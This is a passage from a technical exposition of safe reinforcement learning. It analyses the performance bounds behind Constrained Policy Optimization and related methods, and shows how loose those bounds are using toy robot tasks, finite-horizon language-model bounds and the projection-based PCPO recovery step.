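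L_f(π') − D ≤ J(π') − J(π) ≤ L_f(π') + D, with D = 2γε_f/(1−γ)² · E[TV(s)].

Setting f = V^π turns the expected one-step error into the advantage. L_f becomes the familiar surrogate L, and ε_f becomes ε, the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy's actions. The lower half is then Corollary 1:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ L(π') − 2γε/(1−γ)² · E[TV(s)].

At no point does the proof need the signal r to be something desirable. It needs only a number for each step and a discounted sum. Replacing rewards with costs in the upper half gives Corollary 2:

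J_C(π') − J_C(π) ≤ L_C(π') + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² · E[TV(s)].

Cost needs the upper bound because underestimating it can lead to a constraint violation. Lemma 3 contains neither rewards nor costs, so a task with several costs needs no further analysis of the state distributions. Each cost has its own ε_C, but the bounds all use the same average TV distance.

Trust-region methods limit KL divergence, so Corollary 3 replaces E[TV(s)] in all these bounds with √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence averaged over d^π. Achiam and colleagues use KL(new‖old), whereas Schulman and colleagues constrain KL(old‖new). Pinsker's inequality holds for either order, so the corollary also covers TRPO's trust region.

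The 2015 theorem follows from Corollary 1 by replacing two quantities with upper bounds. The average TV distance is at most α, which is again the largest TV distance in any state, and ε is at most 2αA_max by the coupling argument. Substituting both bounds gives a penalty of 4γα²A_max/(1−γ)², the one Schulman and colleagues published. The 2017 penalty is therefore never larger than the 2015 one.

The 2017 bound is not always tighter than the 2013 bound of Pirotta and colleagues, although Achiam and colleagues describe it as tighter. The 2013 bound uses half the spread of the expected advantage, while the 2017 bound uses its largest absolute value. If the policies differ equally in every state and the expected advantage has the same sign everywhere, the 2013 penalty is at most half the 2017 one. The half-spread could also replace ε in the 2017 proof, because the differences d^π'(s) − d^π(s)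 sum to zero there too.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" also calls the bounds tight, because all three expressions are zero when π' = π. This is a weak sense of "tight", since any penalty that is zero at the old policy would qualify. Kakade and Langford made a much stronger claim of tightness for their 2002 bound.

### What the choice of f changes

Theorem 1 holds for every f, but some choices make it far more useful than others. With f = 0, the one-step error is the cost itself. The robot's cost depends only on where it stands, so L_f predicts no change for any new policy. The penalty must therefore cover the entire change, and it shrinks only in proportion to Δ. With f = V^π, L_f captures the change to first order. The penalty shrinks like Δ², because ε_C and the average TV distance both go to zero as the new policy approaches the old one.

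In theory, f = V^π' is an even better choice. The expected one-step error g(s) is then zero in every state, because the new policy's advantages average to zero under its own actions. The penalty therefore disappears and the prediction is exact. This is the performance difference lemma with the two policies exchanged, so the states come from the old policy and the advantages belong to the new one. The agent has data from the old policy's states but doesn't have V^π', and Achiam and colleagues point out that evaluating it separately for each candidate would take too much computation.

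Based on this case, they interpret the penalty coefficient as reflecting the mismatch between f and V^π'. A short calculation shows that ε_f is at most (1+γ) times the largest gap between f and V^π' in any state.

The theorem also holds if f is a critic, meaning a learned approximation of V^π. The inequality remains valid even if the critic is inaccurate, provided that the surrogate and ε_f both use the critic's one-step errors, but the penalty is larger. Because the critic's errors don't vanish when the policies coincide, the penalty near the old policy shrinks in proportion to the policy change rather than to its square. The −1 in L_f has no effect with exact values, because π's advantages average to zero. With a critic, it subtracts a constant, and omitting that constant would shift the predicted cost and therefore the position of the limit.

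### The penalised update

Achiam and colleagues use the corollaries to construct two different updates. One puts both bounds directly into the optimisation problem. With K for the average KL divergence, the agent

- maximises L(π') − β√K,
- subject to J_C(π) + L_C(π') + β_C√K ≤ b.

Corollary 3 supplies the coefficients, β = √2·γε/(1−γ)² and β_C = √2·γε_C/(1−γ)².

If the old policy meets the limit, it is an allowed candidate, because both surrogates and K are zero when π' = π. Its score is zero, so the return can't fall, for the same reason as in the idealised procedure of 2015. The left side of the constraint is an upper bound on J_C(π'), so the new policy meets the limit too, and the same argument applies to the next update. Therefore, if the initial policy meets the limit, the return never falls and every policy in the sequence satisfies J_C ≤ b.

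This is the update for which the paper's claim of higher reward and satisfied constraints is true, except that the return may stay the same. Achiam and colleagues did not use it in their experiments because the penalties are large when the discount factor is near 1 and the steps might be small.

How small depends on how the agent handles ε, which is different for every candidate. Suppose that it recomputes ε each time. The surrogate is an average of expected advantages divided by 1−γ, so it is at most ε/(1−γ). A candidate can score above zero only if

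√(K/2) < (1−γ)/(2γ).

This is the threshold from the 2015 theorem, but applied to the average change instead of the largest. At γ = 0.995, K must be below about 0.0000126 to meet it, nearly 800 times smaller than the δ = 0.01 used in the paper's experiments.

Alternatively, β could be a single number for the whole update, as the paper's notation suggests, but it would then have to be large enough for every candidate. If the policy class is rich enough, some candidate always takes the action with the largest absolute advantage, so A_max has to replace ε. The penalty is then proportional to √K, so near the old policy it grows in proportion to the step size, as the surrogate does. The surrogate is at most √2·A_max·√K/(1−γ), and the penalty is γ/(1−γ) times this bound. If γ is above one half, the penalty exceeds the surrogate for any change of policy, so the best candidate is the old policy.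 The guarantee still holds, but only because the policy never changes. The 2015 penalty avoids this problem because it grows with the square of the step size.

The cost constraint slows the agent further as J_C(π) approaches the limit b. Once J_C(π) equals b, the constraint allows a candidate policy only if its predicted cost is lower by at least β_C√K. This rules out any update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged, even if it would raise the return.

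### The trust-region update and its two propositions

The second update, which Achiam and colleagues named Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), drops both penalties and adds a trust region. The agent

- maximises L(π'),
- subject to J_C(π) + L_C(π') ≤ b and K ≤ δ.

The constraint now applies to the predicted cost, without a margin for the policy-shift error. This lets the agent use the whole trust region but weakens the guarantees.

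Proposition 1 concerns the return after a trust-region update without a cost constraint, such as TRPO's:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)².

L(π') is at least zero because the old policy is a candidate and its surrogate is zero. By Corollaries 1 and 3, the true change can be lower than L(π') by at most 2γε/(1−γ)² · √(K/2). Since K is at most δ, and 2√(δ/2) = √(2δ), the true change is at least −√(2δ)γε/(1−γ)².

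Proposition 2 concerns the cost after a CPO update:

J_C(π') ≤ b + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1−γ)².

By Corollaries 2 and 3, J_C(π') is at most J_C(π) + L_C(π') plus the same kind of penalty. The update's cost constraint limits J_C(π) + L_C(π') to b, and K ≤ δ limits the penalty.

The second proof requires the update to include the cost constraint. OmniSafe's documentation states the cost bound for the trust-region update without that constraint, in which case the bound is false. If the robot earned its reward inside the zone, then without the constraint it would stay there longer after each update, and b would not affect where it stopped.

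Both allowances grow quickly as γ approaches 1; at γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the factor that multiplies ε_C is about 5,600. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends Proposition 2 to a constraint that accounts for the spread of the cost as well as its average, and finds the same dependence on 1/(1−γ)². It notes that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks to match. Because the allowance depends on the square root of δ, keeping it constant when 1−γ is halved requires dividing δ by about 16, if ε_C stays the same.

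### What the propositions assume

Achiam and colleagues state both propositions for the exact solution of the update, with true advantages, cost returns and divergences, but the proofs don't require the new policy to maximize the surrogate. Proposition 2 holds for any policy that satisfies the two constraints, and Proposition 1 holds for any policy in the trust region with a surrogate of at least zero. As with TRPO, the guarantees still hold after an approximate search if the policy it returns meets these conditions. The practical version of CPO uses the same approximations as TRPO and also shortens the step until the constraints hold, but it can check them only with sample estimates.

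The update problem must also have a feasible solution. If J_C(π) ≤ b, the old policy is one. If the old policy is over the limit, which Proposition 2 permits, the trust region may contain no candidate whose predicted cost is low enough. Within the region, the predicted cost can fall by at most √(2δ)·A_C,max/(1−γ), where A_C,max is the largest absolute cost advantage. The permitted excess is √(2δ)·γε_C/(1−γ)², which at γ = 0.995 is larger than that maximum fall whenever ε_C is more than about 0.5% of A_C,max. So the propositions don't rule out an update that exceeds the limit by more than the next one can correct. When no candidate is feasible, CPO switches to a recovery step that only tries to lower the cost. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) proves separate bounds for policies that already violate the constraint.

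Proposition 1's bound on the return may not hold when the old policy exceeds the cost limit, even if the update has a feasible solution. Achiam and colleagues say that CPO inherits Proposition 1 because it is a trust-region method, but the proof requires the old policy to be an allowed candidate, and in CPO it is not allowed if J_C(π) > b. The agent may then have to accept a negative surrogate to reduce the predicted cost, and Proposition 1 does not account for that loss. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the claim unchanged, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* makes the same claim for its own update. A weaker guarantee still holds because the surrogate can't fall below −√(2δ)·A_max/(1−γ) anywhere in the trust region. Adding the size of this drop to the loss that Proposition 1 allows covers the missing case.

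ε_C is the hardest quantity to estimate. It depends on the new policy, so the agent can't know the size of the allowance before choosing that policy. It is also a maximum over all states, so a state that the old policy rarely or never visits may determine it. The data contain few or no examples from such a state, and a limit on the average divergence hardly restricts the new policy there.

The bound on the excess cost shrinks only in proportion to √δ because δ limits the average divergence across states rather than the maximum. Making δ a hundred times smaller therefore makes the bound only ten times smaller. If δ limited the divergence in every state, ε_C would be at most √(2δ)·A_C,max, and the bound would shrink in proportion to δ. An average limit does not limit ε_C in this way.

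Achiam and colleagues prove their theorem for finite sets of states and actions, although the robots in their experiments have continuous ones. Schulman and colleagues restricted their proof in the same way and noted that integrals can replace the sums. With continuous states, ε_C is a maximum over infinitely many states, and the agent has visited only a finite sample of them.

### Many updates in a row

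The excess cost does not accumulate across updates. Each CPO update starts from J_C(π), the actual cost return of the current policy, which already includes any earlier excess. The constraint then brings the prediction back to b. After a thousand updates, the guarantee for the latest policy is still b plus a single allowance, which depends only on the latest update's ε_C.

In the robot example with b = 1.03, an update raised the probability of staying in the zone to 0.26. Its predicted cost met the limit, but its true cost return was 1.051. At the next update, the agent has to find a candidate whose predicted cost is lower by 0.021. If it changes only the probability of staying, it has to reduce it to about 0.24. The true cost return is then 1.0304, which reduces the excess from 0.021 to 0.0004. The policy-shift error is very small this time because the correction is small.

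The result is different if the update has no cost constraint to anchor it. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies Corollaries 2 and 3 to an algorithm that sets the network's parameters in a step without a cost constraint. Its basic bound is therefore

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + ((1−γ) + √(2δ)·γ)·ε_C/(1−γ)².

The extra term with 1−γ accounts for the predicted rise in cost, which that step does not limit. The bound starts from the old policy's cost instead of b, so if it were applied repeatedly, the permitted rises would accumulate.

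Losses of return in CPO can add up in the same way, because Proposition 1 compares each policy only with the one before it. The propositions do not rule out a long decline in return, even if every update has a predicted gain of zero or more.

Theorem 1 applies to rewards and costs alike, so a designer could prevent such a decline by treating the negative of the reward as an additional cost. A limit of −J_min on this cost requires a return of at least J_min. Proposition 2 then guarantees that the return stays above J_min minus one allowance, however many updates came before. But each update would have to satisfy both constraints, so the trust region would more often contain no acceptable candidate.

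## How loose the 2017 bound is

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, for which Proposition 2 allows an excess cost of about 5,629 times ε_C. A robot with a cost of 0 or 1 per step can't have a cost return above 200. Two of their robots had a limit of b = 10, and for them the proposition gives a bound below 200 only if ε_C is below 0.034.

This condition is strict. Suppose that in some state, one of two actions has an expected future cost 10 higher than the other's. If the new policy raises the probability of the higher-cost action by more than 0.0034, the proposition no longer rules out any cost return.

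Much of the looseness comes from Lemma 3. With δ = 0.01, the average TV distance can reach 0.0707, and the lemma's upper bound on the summed absolute difference between the two state distributions is then about 28, although that difference can't exceed 2.

When ε_C = 1, reducing the allowed excess to 1 would require a δ of about 3×10⁻¹⁰, roughly 30 million times smaller than the value used in the experiments.

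The costs in those experiments stayed much closer to the limit. In the two tasks with the simplest robot, where the limits were 5 and 0.1, Achiam and colleagues report that the average cost followed the limit almost exactly. Their curves average over five runs, so a bad update in a single run might not be visible, but the curves show no errors anywhere near the size that the proposition permits.

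### A pit two steps away

A three-state task is small enough to compare the bound with the true error. A robot starts on an open floor. Taking the risky action once moves it to the edge of a pit, and taking it again moves it into the pit, where it stays forever at a cost of 1 per step. The safe action keeps it on the floor or returns it from the edge to the floor. With γ = 0.9, the cost return can't exceed 8.1, because the robot needs two steps to reach the pit.

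The old policy takes the risky action with probability 0.01, both on the floor and at the edge, and has a cost return of 0.008. The table shows what happens when the new policy raises this probability in both places. The TV penalty is from Corollary 2, and the KL penalty is its replacement in Corollary 3.

| New risky probability | True rise in cost | Surrogate | Policy-shift error | TV penalty | KL penalty |
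|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0237 | 0.0160 | 0.0077 | 0.162 | 0.716 |
| 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.0638 | 0.118 | 2.59 | 9.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.684 | 0.144 | 0.540 | 13.1 | 39.1 |

The surrogate underestimates the cost because the robot has to take two risks in a row. Doubling the probability of taking each risk roughly quadruples the actual cost, but only triples the surrogate's estimate. The surrogate accounts for the changes at the floor and at the edge separately, but omits the extra cost from the two changes together.

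The TV penalty is 21 to 24 times the true error in every row. The bound is still useful in the first row, where it guarantees that the cost rises by at most 0.178. The average KL divergence there is about 0.004, well inside CPO's trust region. In the last row, the penalty alone exceeds the highest cost return any policy can have.

### Where the slack arises

Each step of the 2017 proof replaces an exact quantity with a larger one that is easier to handle. f(s) denotes the new policy's expected cost advantage in state s. For the update from 0.01 to 0.02, the penalty grows as follows.

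| Replacement | Penalty afterwards | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| None (the true policy-shift error) | 0.0077 | |
| f(s) by its largest absolute value, ε_C | 0.0199 | 2.6 times |
| The distance between the state distributions by Lemma 3 | 0.162 | 8.1 times |
| Average TV distance by average KL divergence | 0.716 | 4.4 times |
| The actual KL divergence by δ = 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.6 times |

Together these steps make the allowance in Proposition 2 almost 150 times the true error.

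**The maximum over states.** At the edge of the pit, f is 0.09. On the floor it is about 0.0008, and in the pit it is zero because the robot has nothing left to decide. Hölder's inequality weights every difference between the two state distributions by the value of f at the edge. In this task, that loosens the bound by a factor of only 2.6, but the factor has no upper limit. Suppose the building has another ledge that neither policy reaches, where the old policy always steps back and the new one always steps into the pit. Then ε_C rises from 0.09 to 9 and the TV penalty from 0.162 to 16.2, while the true error and the average divergence stay the same. A maximum over the states that the two policies visit would be enough for the proof, but the agent doesn't know which states the new policy will visit.

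Another choice of norms in Hölder's inequality might give a tighter bound. Pairing the Euclidean norms of the two factors would give 0.0129 here instead of 0.0199, but Lemma 3 would then need a new proof and probably further assumptions about the task. The lemma adds up the differences between two distributions over time, which works because a time step never increases their summed absolute difference. A time step can increase their Euclidean distance, for instance when many states all lead to the same one.

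Some recent work also takes a maximum over states for the distance between the policies. For *FERPO*, an algorithm for training robots in simulation, Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026) start from a penalty with the same constant as the 2015 theorem and the squared TV distance in the worst state, plus a term for the randomness of the policy. In practice they limit the average KL divergence, which they say does not guarantee the worst-state bound. In the pit task, the 2015 penalty is 0.32, twice the 2017 penalty.

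Lemma 3 causes the largest loss in the table. It allows a summed difference of 0.180 between the state distributions, when the true figure is 0.022. Like the coupling proof of 2015, the lemma treats every separation as permanent, but in the pit task most separations last one step. If the new policy takes the robot to the edge while the old one leaves it on the floor, the next safe action puts the robot on the floor in both cases. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds discounted costs using a measure of how fast such differences fade, and its bound stays finite as γ approaches 1.

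When the probability of the risky action goes from 0.01 to 0.02, the TV distance is 0.01, but Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.044. The inequality is nearly exact for a small shift between two equally likely actions and gets looser as the action gets rarer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is also loose for language models when the change affects only a few of the possible words.

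This affects CPO's robots less because their policies are Gaussian. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training image generators, gives exact formulas for two Gaussians with the same variance. If their means are m standard deviations apart, the KL divergence is m²/2 and the TV distance is 2Φ(m/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a KL divergence of 0.01, the TV distance is 0.056, while Pinsker's inequality gives 0.071, about 25 per cent higher. CPO also learns the variances, so these formulas apply to its policies only while the variances barely change.

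Corollary 3 loosens the bound by using Jensen's inequality to replace the average of square roots with the square root of the average. This makes almost no difference in the pit task, because the policy changes equally in the two states where the robot has a choice. It makes more difference when the change is confined to a few states. If the KL divergence is the same across a fraction q of the old policy's visits and zero elsewhere, the square root of the average is larger by a factor of 1/√q. That factor is 3.3 for the warehouse robot whose policy changes only inside the forbidden zone (q = 0.09), and 100 for a change that affects one visit in 10,000.

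### Tasks in which the bound is almost exact

A bound that is loose by a factor of 20 in one task may still be the tightest possible, because it has to hold for every task. For example, a robot starts in a room where every action is free. It can stay there or move to a second room, which it can't leave. In the second room, one action is free and the other costs 1. The old policy always stays in the first room, and would choose the free action in the second. At each step, the new policy has probability α of moving if it is in the first room, and probability α of taking the costly action if it is in the second.

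The old policy never sees the second room, so the surrogate predicts no change in cost. The true rise is

γα² / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γα)).

The expected advantage f is zero in the first room and α in the second, so half its spread is α/2. As the previous sections showed, half the spread can replace ε_C in the bound. The penalty is then

γα² / (1−γ)².

The true error divided by this penalty is (1−γ)/(1−γ+γα), which approaches 1 as α becomes small. At γ = 0.9, the ratio is 0.917 for α = 0.01 and 0.991 for α = 0.001. Therefore, no smaller constant can replace the one in the half-spread bound, and no smaller factor can replace 1/(1−γ)², unless the bound uses more information about the task.

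The original bound, which uses ε_C, is twice as large in this task, but it also becomes nearly exact if the advantages have opposite signs. This happens if the other action lowers the cost by 1 in the first room, while still leading to the second, and raises it by 1 in the second. Then ε_C and half the spread both equal α, and the true error doubles. Except for the reversed signs, this is the same as the example with no way back in the discussion of the 2002 bound.

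This is a much stronger kind of tightness than the kind Achiam and colleagues claim, which requires only that both sides are zero when π' = π.

An average over states can also miss changes in the second room, which the old policy never visits. Suppose the new policy leaves the first room with probability 0.01 and then always takes the costly action in the second. Its average TV distance from the old policy is only 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the surrogate is still zero, but the true cost rises by 0.826. The half-spread bound gives 0.9, and any bound that uses only the average TV distance and the spread of f has to be about this large.

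CPO's trust region would exclude this update, because the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is infinite if the old policy never leaves the room. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first in the divergence they used for TRPO. In that order, the average divergence is 0.01005, slightly above CPO's δ.

### Refinements that cost nothing

Replacing ε_C with half the spread of f tightens the 2017 bound without new data or assumptions. In the pit task, this halves the TV penalty, from 0.162 to 0.081 in the first row and from 13.1 to 6.55 in the last. The bound on the new cost return in the last row is then 6.70, which for the first time is below the maximum of 8.1.

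The second refinement is to cap the summed difference between the state distributions at 2. The policy-shift error is then at most

(max f − min f)/(2(1−γ)) · min(2, 2γ/(1−γ) · E[TV(s)]).

The cap takes effect once the average TV distance exceeds (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.995. CPO's trust region permits a distance 14 times as large. At CPO's settings, the cap alone reduces the allowance from 5,629ε_C to 400ε_C, and adding the half-spread can reduce it to as little as 200ε_C. With b = 10 and the cap alone, the bound rules out some cost returns for ε_C up to 0.475. With both refinements, that limit rises to 0.95 in the best case.

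When the cap takes effect, however, an even simpler bound does at least as well. By the performance difference lemma, the true change in cost is an average of f divided by 1−γ, so

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + max f/(1−γ).

The surrogate is an average of f too, so it is never below min f/(1−γ). Adding the capped penalty to it gives at least max f/(1−γ), so the surrogate does not improve the guarantee for updates this large.

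The KL version has a further weakness. Corollary 3 applies Pinsker's inequality in each state and then lets Lemma 3 add up the results over time. Li and colleagues instead apply the inequality once, to everything that has happened so far. They use it for language models, but the argument also works for discounted costs. Both policies face the same starting states and transition probabilities, so the KL divergence between their histories up to step t is just the sum of the expected divergences at the earlier steps. Pinsker's inequality takes the square root of this sum, so the permitted distance between the histories grows like √t instead of t. Averaging over t with weights (1−γ)γ^t gives

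Σ |d^π' − d^π| ≤ √(2γK/(1−γ)).

The policy-shift error is at most ε_C·√(2γK)/(1−γ)^(3/2), where K is the average KL divergence of the old policy from the new one. For γ above one half, this is smaller than the penalty in Corollary 3 by a factor of √(γ/(1−γ)), or about 14 at γ = 0.995. At CPO's settings, the limit on the summed difference falls from 28 to 1.995, just below the trivial maximum. If ε_C = 1 and an excess of 1 is allowed, δ can now be 6×10⁻⁸, which is about 200 times its previous value but still far below 0.01.

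This doesn't contradict the two-room example, which shows only that the constant in the TV bound can't be lower. The agent can compute both bounds and use the smaller one. The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters, because the sum over earlier steps requires the old policy first, while CPO limits the divergence with the new policy first. The two orders give the same value for Gaussians with equal variances.

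The bound can be tightened further when episodes end. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a robot collects apples and avoids bombs for 15 steps. The infinite-horizon theorem can describe the end of an episode as a zero-cost state that the robot never leaves. All runs are in that state after step 15, but Lemma 3 still counts their earlier differences at every later step. Suppose the two policies differ by a TV distance of α in every state before the end. The 2017 penalty is then about 5,765ε_Cα. After t steps, the state distributions can be at most tα apart in TV distance, and adding up the errors over the 15 steps gives a penalty of 200ε_Cα.

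### Bounds for a fixed number of steps

A fixed horizon is the natural setting for language models. A model writes a response y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually receives a single reward R(y) for the whole response. The reward is not discounted, so γ is 1 and the 2017 penalty is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for responses of T tokens.

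Each token is an action, and the prompt together with the tokens so far is the state. Let ρ_t be the ratio of the new policy's probability for token t to the old policy's. The surrogate is the expected value of R(y)·Σ(ρ_t − 1) under the old policy, and the true change in reward is the surrogate minus

E[R(y) · Σ_t (ρ_t − 1)(1 − ρ_{t+1}ρ_{t+2}…ρ_T)].

This expression for the error is exact. Each term is the product of a change at token t and a later change, so an error again requires two changes, as in TRPO's coupling proof. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training with data from an outdated policy, uses the same identity.

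To bound the error, Qi and colleagues replace R(y) by its largest absolute value ξ and take absolute values of the two factors. The first then averages to twice the TV distance at token t, and the second to twice the TV distance between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. If the largest TV distance at any token is τ, the distance over the rest is at most (T−t)τ, and the sum over t gives a penalty of

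2ξT(T−1)τ².

Alternatively, the distance over the rest can be bounded by 1, the maximum for any TV distance. The penalty is then 4ξS, where S is the expected sum of the token-level TV distances. This step corresponds to capping the summed difference at 2. S is at most Tτ, so the penalty grows linearly with the length of the response instead of quadratically. Both bounds hold, so Qi and colleagues use the smaller one. Ping and colleagues derive the same pair of bounds for flow models, which turn random noise into an image over a fixed number of steps. The number of steps replaces T in their bounds.

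For long responses the linear penalty, 4ξS, is far smaller than the quadratic one, but the linear bound can never guarantee that an update improves the reward. The surrogate can't exceed 2ξS, because it averages ξ times the same absolute ratios, so subtracting the penalty leaves at most −2ξS. The bound can only limit a loss, and a simpler argument does that at least as well. Qi and colleagues prove as a lemma that the TV distance between the two distributions over whole responses is at most S, so the expected reward can't fall by more than 2ξS. This argument doesn't need a surrogate.

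Only the quadratic bound can certify an improvement, and only if the TV distance τ is below 1/(T−1). This limit is 0.11 for a flow model with ten steps, which allows meaningful updates, but only 0.00024 for a response of 4,096 tokens.

Li and colleagues computed several bounds for this length, with rewards between 0 and 1. In their example, the largest KL divergence at any token is 0.0001, and the expected KL divergences sum to 0.01 over the response. The bounds in the first column use only these two numbers. Those in the second column also use a largest token-level TV distance of 0.005 and a TV distance of 0.05 between the distributions over whole responses.

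| How the bound limits the distance between histories | KL only | KL and TV |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to t, no cap | 1,677 | 839 |
| Grows in proportion to t, capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Grows like √t, from Pinsker's inequality | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Never exceeds the distance between whole responses | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues call the figure of 1,677 vacuous because the reward can't exceed 1. Their best result, 4.1, is vacuous by the same standard, although they present their method as the first with non-vacuous guarantees for long responses. A bound of 4.1 could certify an improvement only if the surrogate predicted a gain of more than 4.1. They also claim an improvement by a factor of 409, but they get it by comparing a figure from the first column with one from the second. Within either column, the factor is about 205.

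The inputs to the second column directly give a much stronger bound, because if the distributions over whole responses are 0.05 apart in TV distance, the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.05. The experiments also used a threshold of 0.05 on the largest token-level KL divergence, 500 times the value in the example. With that threshold and a summed divergence of 0.01, the KL-only bound in the last row would be 183. The bound can't explain why the training runs with this threshold were stable and improved on competition mathematics.

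All four of these works state their results for rewards. The proofs carry over to costs, because they assume nothing about R except that it is bounded. Taking absolute values limits the error in both directions. Li and colleagues and Ping and colleagues write their bounds on the absolute error, and the steps in Qi and colleagues' proof also bound an error of the opposite sign. With C(y) for the cost of a response, and the surrogate L_C computed from C(y), the quadratic version is

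J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + L_C(π') + 2ξT(T−1)τ².

Here ξ is the largest cost of a whole response. If a response costs 1 when it contains forbidden material and 0 otherwise, ξ is 1. If every forbidden token costs 1, ξ can be as large as the response length T, and the two penalties then grow with the square and the cube of T.

Costs that are never negative allow the same reduction as the half-spread. Subtracting a constant from C(y) changes neither the surrogate nor the error, so a cost between 0 and ξ can be centred on zero, and the bound can then use ξ/2 in place of ξ. The rewards in the table above lie between 0 and 1, so the same step halves every figure there.

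With this refinement, the quadratic bound is exact for a two-token response. Suppose each token is heads or tails, and the response costs 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The old policy chooses heads with probability 0.5 for each token, so its expected cost is 0.5. The new policy chooses heads with probability 0.6. The surrogate predicts no change, because changing the probabilities of one token alone leaves the chance of a match at 0.5. The true expected cost is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The published penalty is 0.04, and the halved penalty is 0.02, which equals the surrogate's error.

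Qi and colleagues misquote the 2015 theorem, giving its penalty as 2γα²A_max/(1−γ)², half the published size. In the same task, if the robot or model incurs the cost at the second step, discounted by γ, the true error is 2γα² and A_max is one half. The misquoted penalty is then γα²/(1−γ)², which is below the true error whenever γ is less than about 0.29. Qi and colleagues' own finite-horizon bounds do not depend on the misquoted theorem.

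## Unsafe starting policies and discount factors near one, 2020 to 2023

A robot that starts with a random policy may be far over its cost limit, b. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost of b or less, CPO's update has no solution, and Proposition 2 doesn't apply because it assumes a solution exists.

### The recovery step

Let v = J_C(π) − b be the old policy's excess cost. Near the old policy, the predicted cost is almost linear in the policy's parameters and the average KL divergence is almost quadratic. Write c for the gradient of the surrogate L_C and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. In this approximation, the smallest divergence that lowers the predicted cost by v is

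R = v² / (2cᵀH⁻¹c).

CPO's update has a solution exactly when R ≤ δ. Otherwise, the recovery step moves to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, for a predicted fall of v√(δ/R). If R = 9δ, the robot needs about three such steps to get back to the limit.

Corollary 3 still holds for a recovery step, and it gives

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) − v√(δ/R) + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1−γ)².

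But this bound can't guarantee that the step lowers the cost unless √(2δ) is below (1−γ)/γ, the same tiny threshold that applied to gains in return under the penalised update.

### Improve first, then project

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a different way to recover from an unsafe policy in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, PCPO, first makes a TRPO update that ignores the cost. If the resulting intermediate policy violates the surrogate constraint, PCPO replaces it with the closest policy that satisfies J_C(π) + L_C(π') ≤ b. A later paper, *CSPO* (2026), points out that PCPO enforces feasibility only after the reward step. However, the agent never runs the intermediate policy, so that policy's cost does no harm.

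The projection has a solution whenever at least one policy satisfies the surrogate constraint, because the second step has no trust region. The new policy may therefore lie outside the first step's trust region, and applying the 2017 bounds requires knowing how far outside.

Yang and colleagues show that if the old policy meets the limit, the projection doesn't move the new policy further from it. The old policy is in the convex set that the agent projects onto, and projecting a point onto a convex set can't take it further from any member of that set. The divergence therefore stays at most δ, and their Theorem 3.1 gives the same allowances as Propositions 1 and 2.

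For an old policy over the limit, their Theorem 3.2 replaces δ with δ + R:

J_C(π') ≤ b + √(2(δ+R))·γε_C/(1−γ)².

In the PCPO bound, R is the squared excess of the starting policy's cost over its limit, times a coefficient α_KL. CPO's update has no solution exactly when R > δ, which makes the effective step δ + R more than 2δ. In those cases, PCPO's allowance is more than √2 times the usual one for the same ε_C. When R = 9δ, PCPO makes the correction in one update, while CPO takes three, and PCPO's allowance is about 3.2 times the usual one.

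Yang and colleagues leave the factor 1/(1−γ) out of the surrogate when they define PCPO's projection, but include it in their proof. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) includes the factor when restating PCPO. Without the factor, a robot over its cost limit at γ = 0.995 would need an update with a predicted fall in cost 200 times as large as the excess.

### Where the extra term comes from

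The proof of Theorem 3.2 temporarily raises the cost limit to J_C(π), the old policy's own cost. The policies whose predicted cost is at most J_C(π) form a larger sublevel set, with the old policy on its boundary. Projecting the intermediate policy onto this set gives a helper policy, which the algorithm does not use. Because the old policy belongs to the set, the argument for a feasible start applies, and the helper is within δ of the old policy.

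The remaining distance is from the helper to the actual new policy. In the linear approximation, the boundaries of the two sets are parallel and their predicted costs differ by v. Moving from one boundary to the other requires a divergence of R.

The proof uses a three-point identity for KL divergence, which contains a cross term as well as the two divergences. Yang and colleagues drop the cross term because δ is small, but that isn't enough to justify dropping it. The term could be about as large as the geometric mean of δ and R, which is not small compared with their sum. A better justification is that, in the quadratic approximation, the cross term is zero when the helper lies on the boundary. The step from the old policy to the helper is then perpendicular to the step from the helper to the new policy in the inner product defined by H, so the two divergences add by the Pythagorean theorem.

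The same calculation gives the divergence exactly. If the reward step changes the predicted cost by u and the projection is needed, the new policy's divergence is

δ + R·(1 − u²/v²),

assuming that the reward step uses the whole trust region. So δ + R is the worst case, which occurs when the reward step leaves the predicted cost unchanged.

Theorem 3.2 can understate the divergence when the quadratic approximation does not hold. Suppose the two-state robot must choose "in" with the same probability p in both states. With γ = 0.9, its cost return is 9p, and the surrogate is exact. The robot starts at p = 0.5, which gives a cost return of 4.5, and the limit is b = 0.45. PCPO meets the limit in one update by lowering p to 0.05. With δ = 0.01, the theorem bounds the divergence of this update at 0.415, but the actual divergence is 0.495. CPO would need about seven recovery steps before a normal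 update could meet the limit. The approximation is good when the cost return exceeds the limit only slightly, but the theorem is also least needed in that case.

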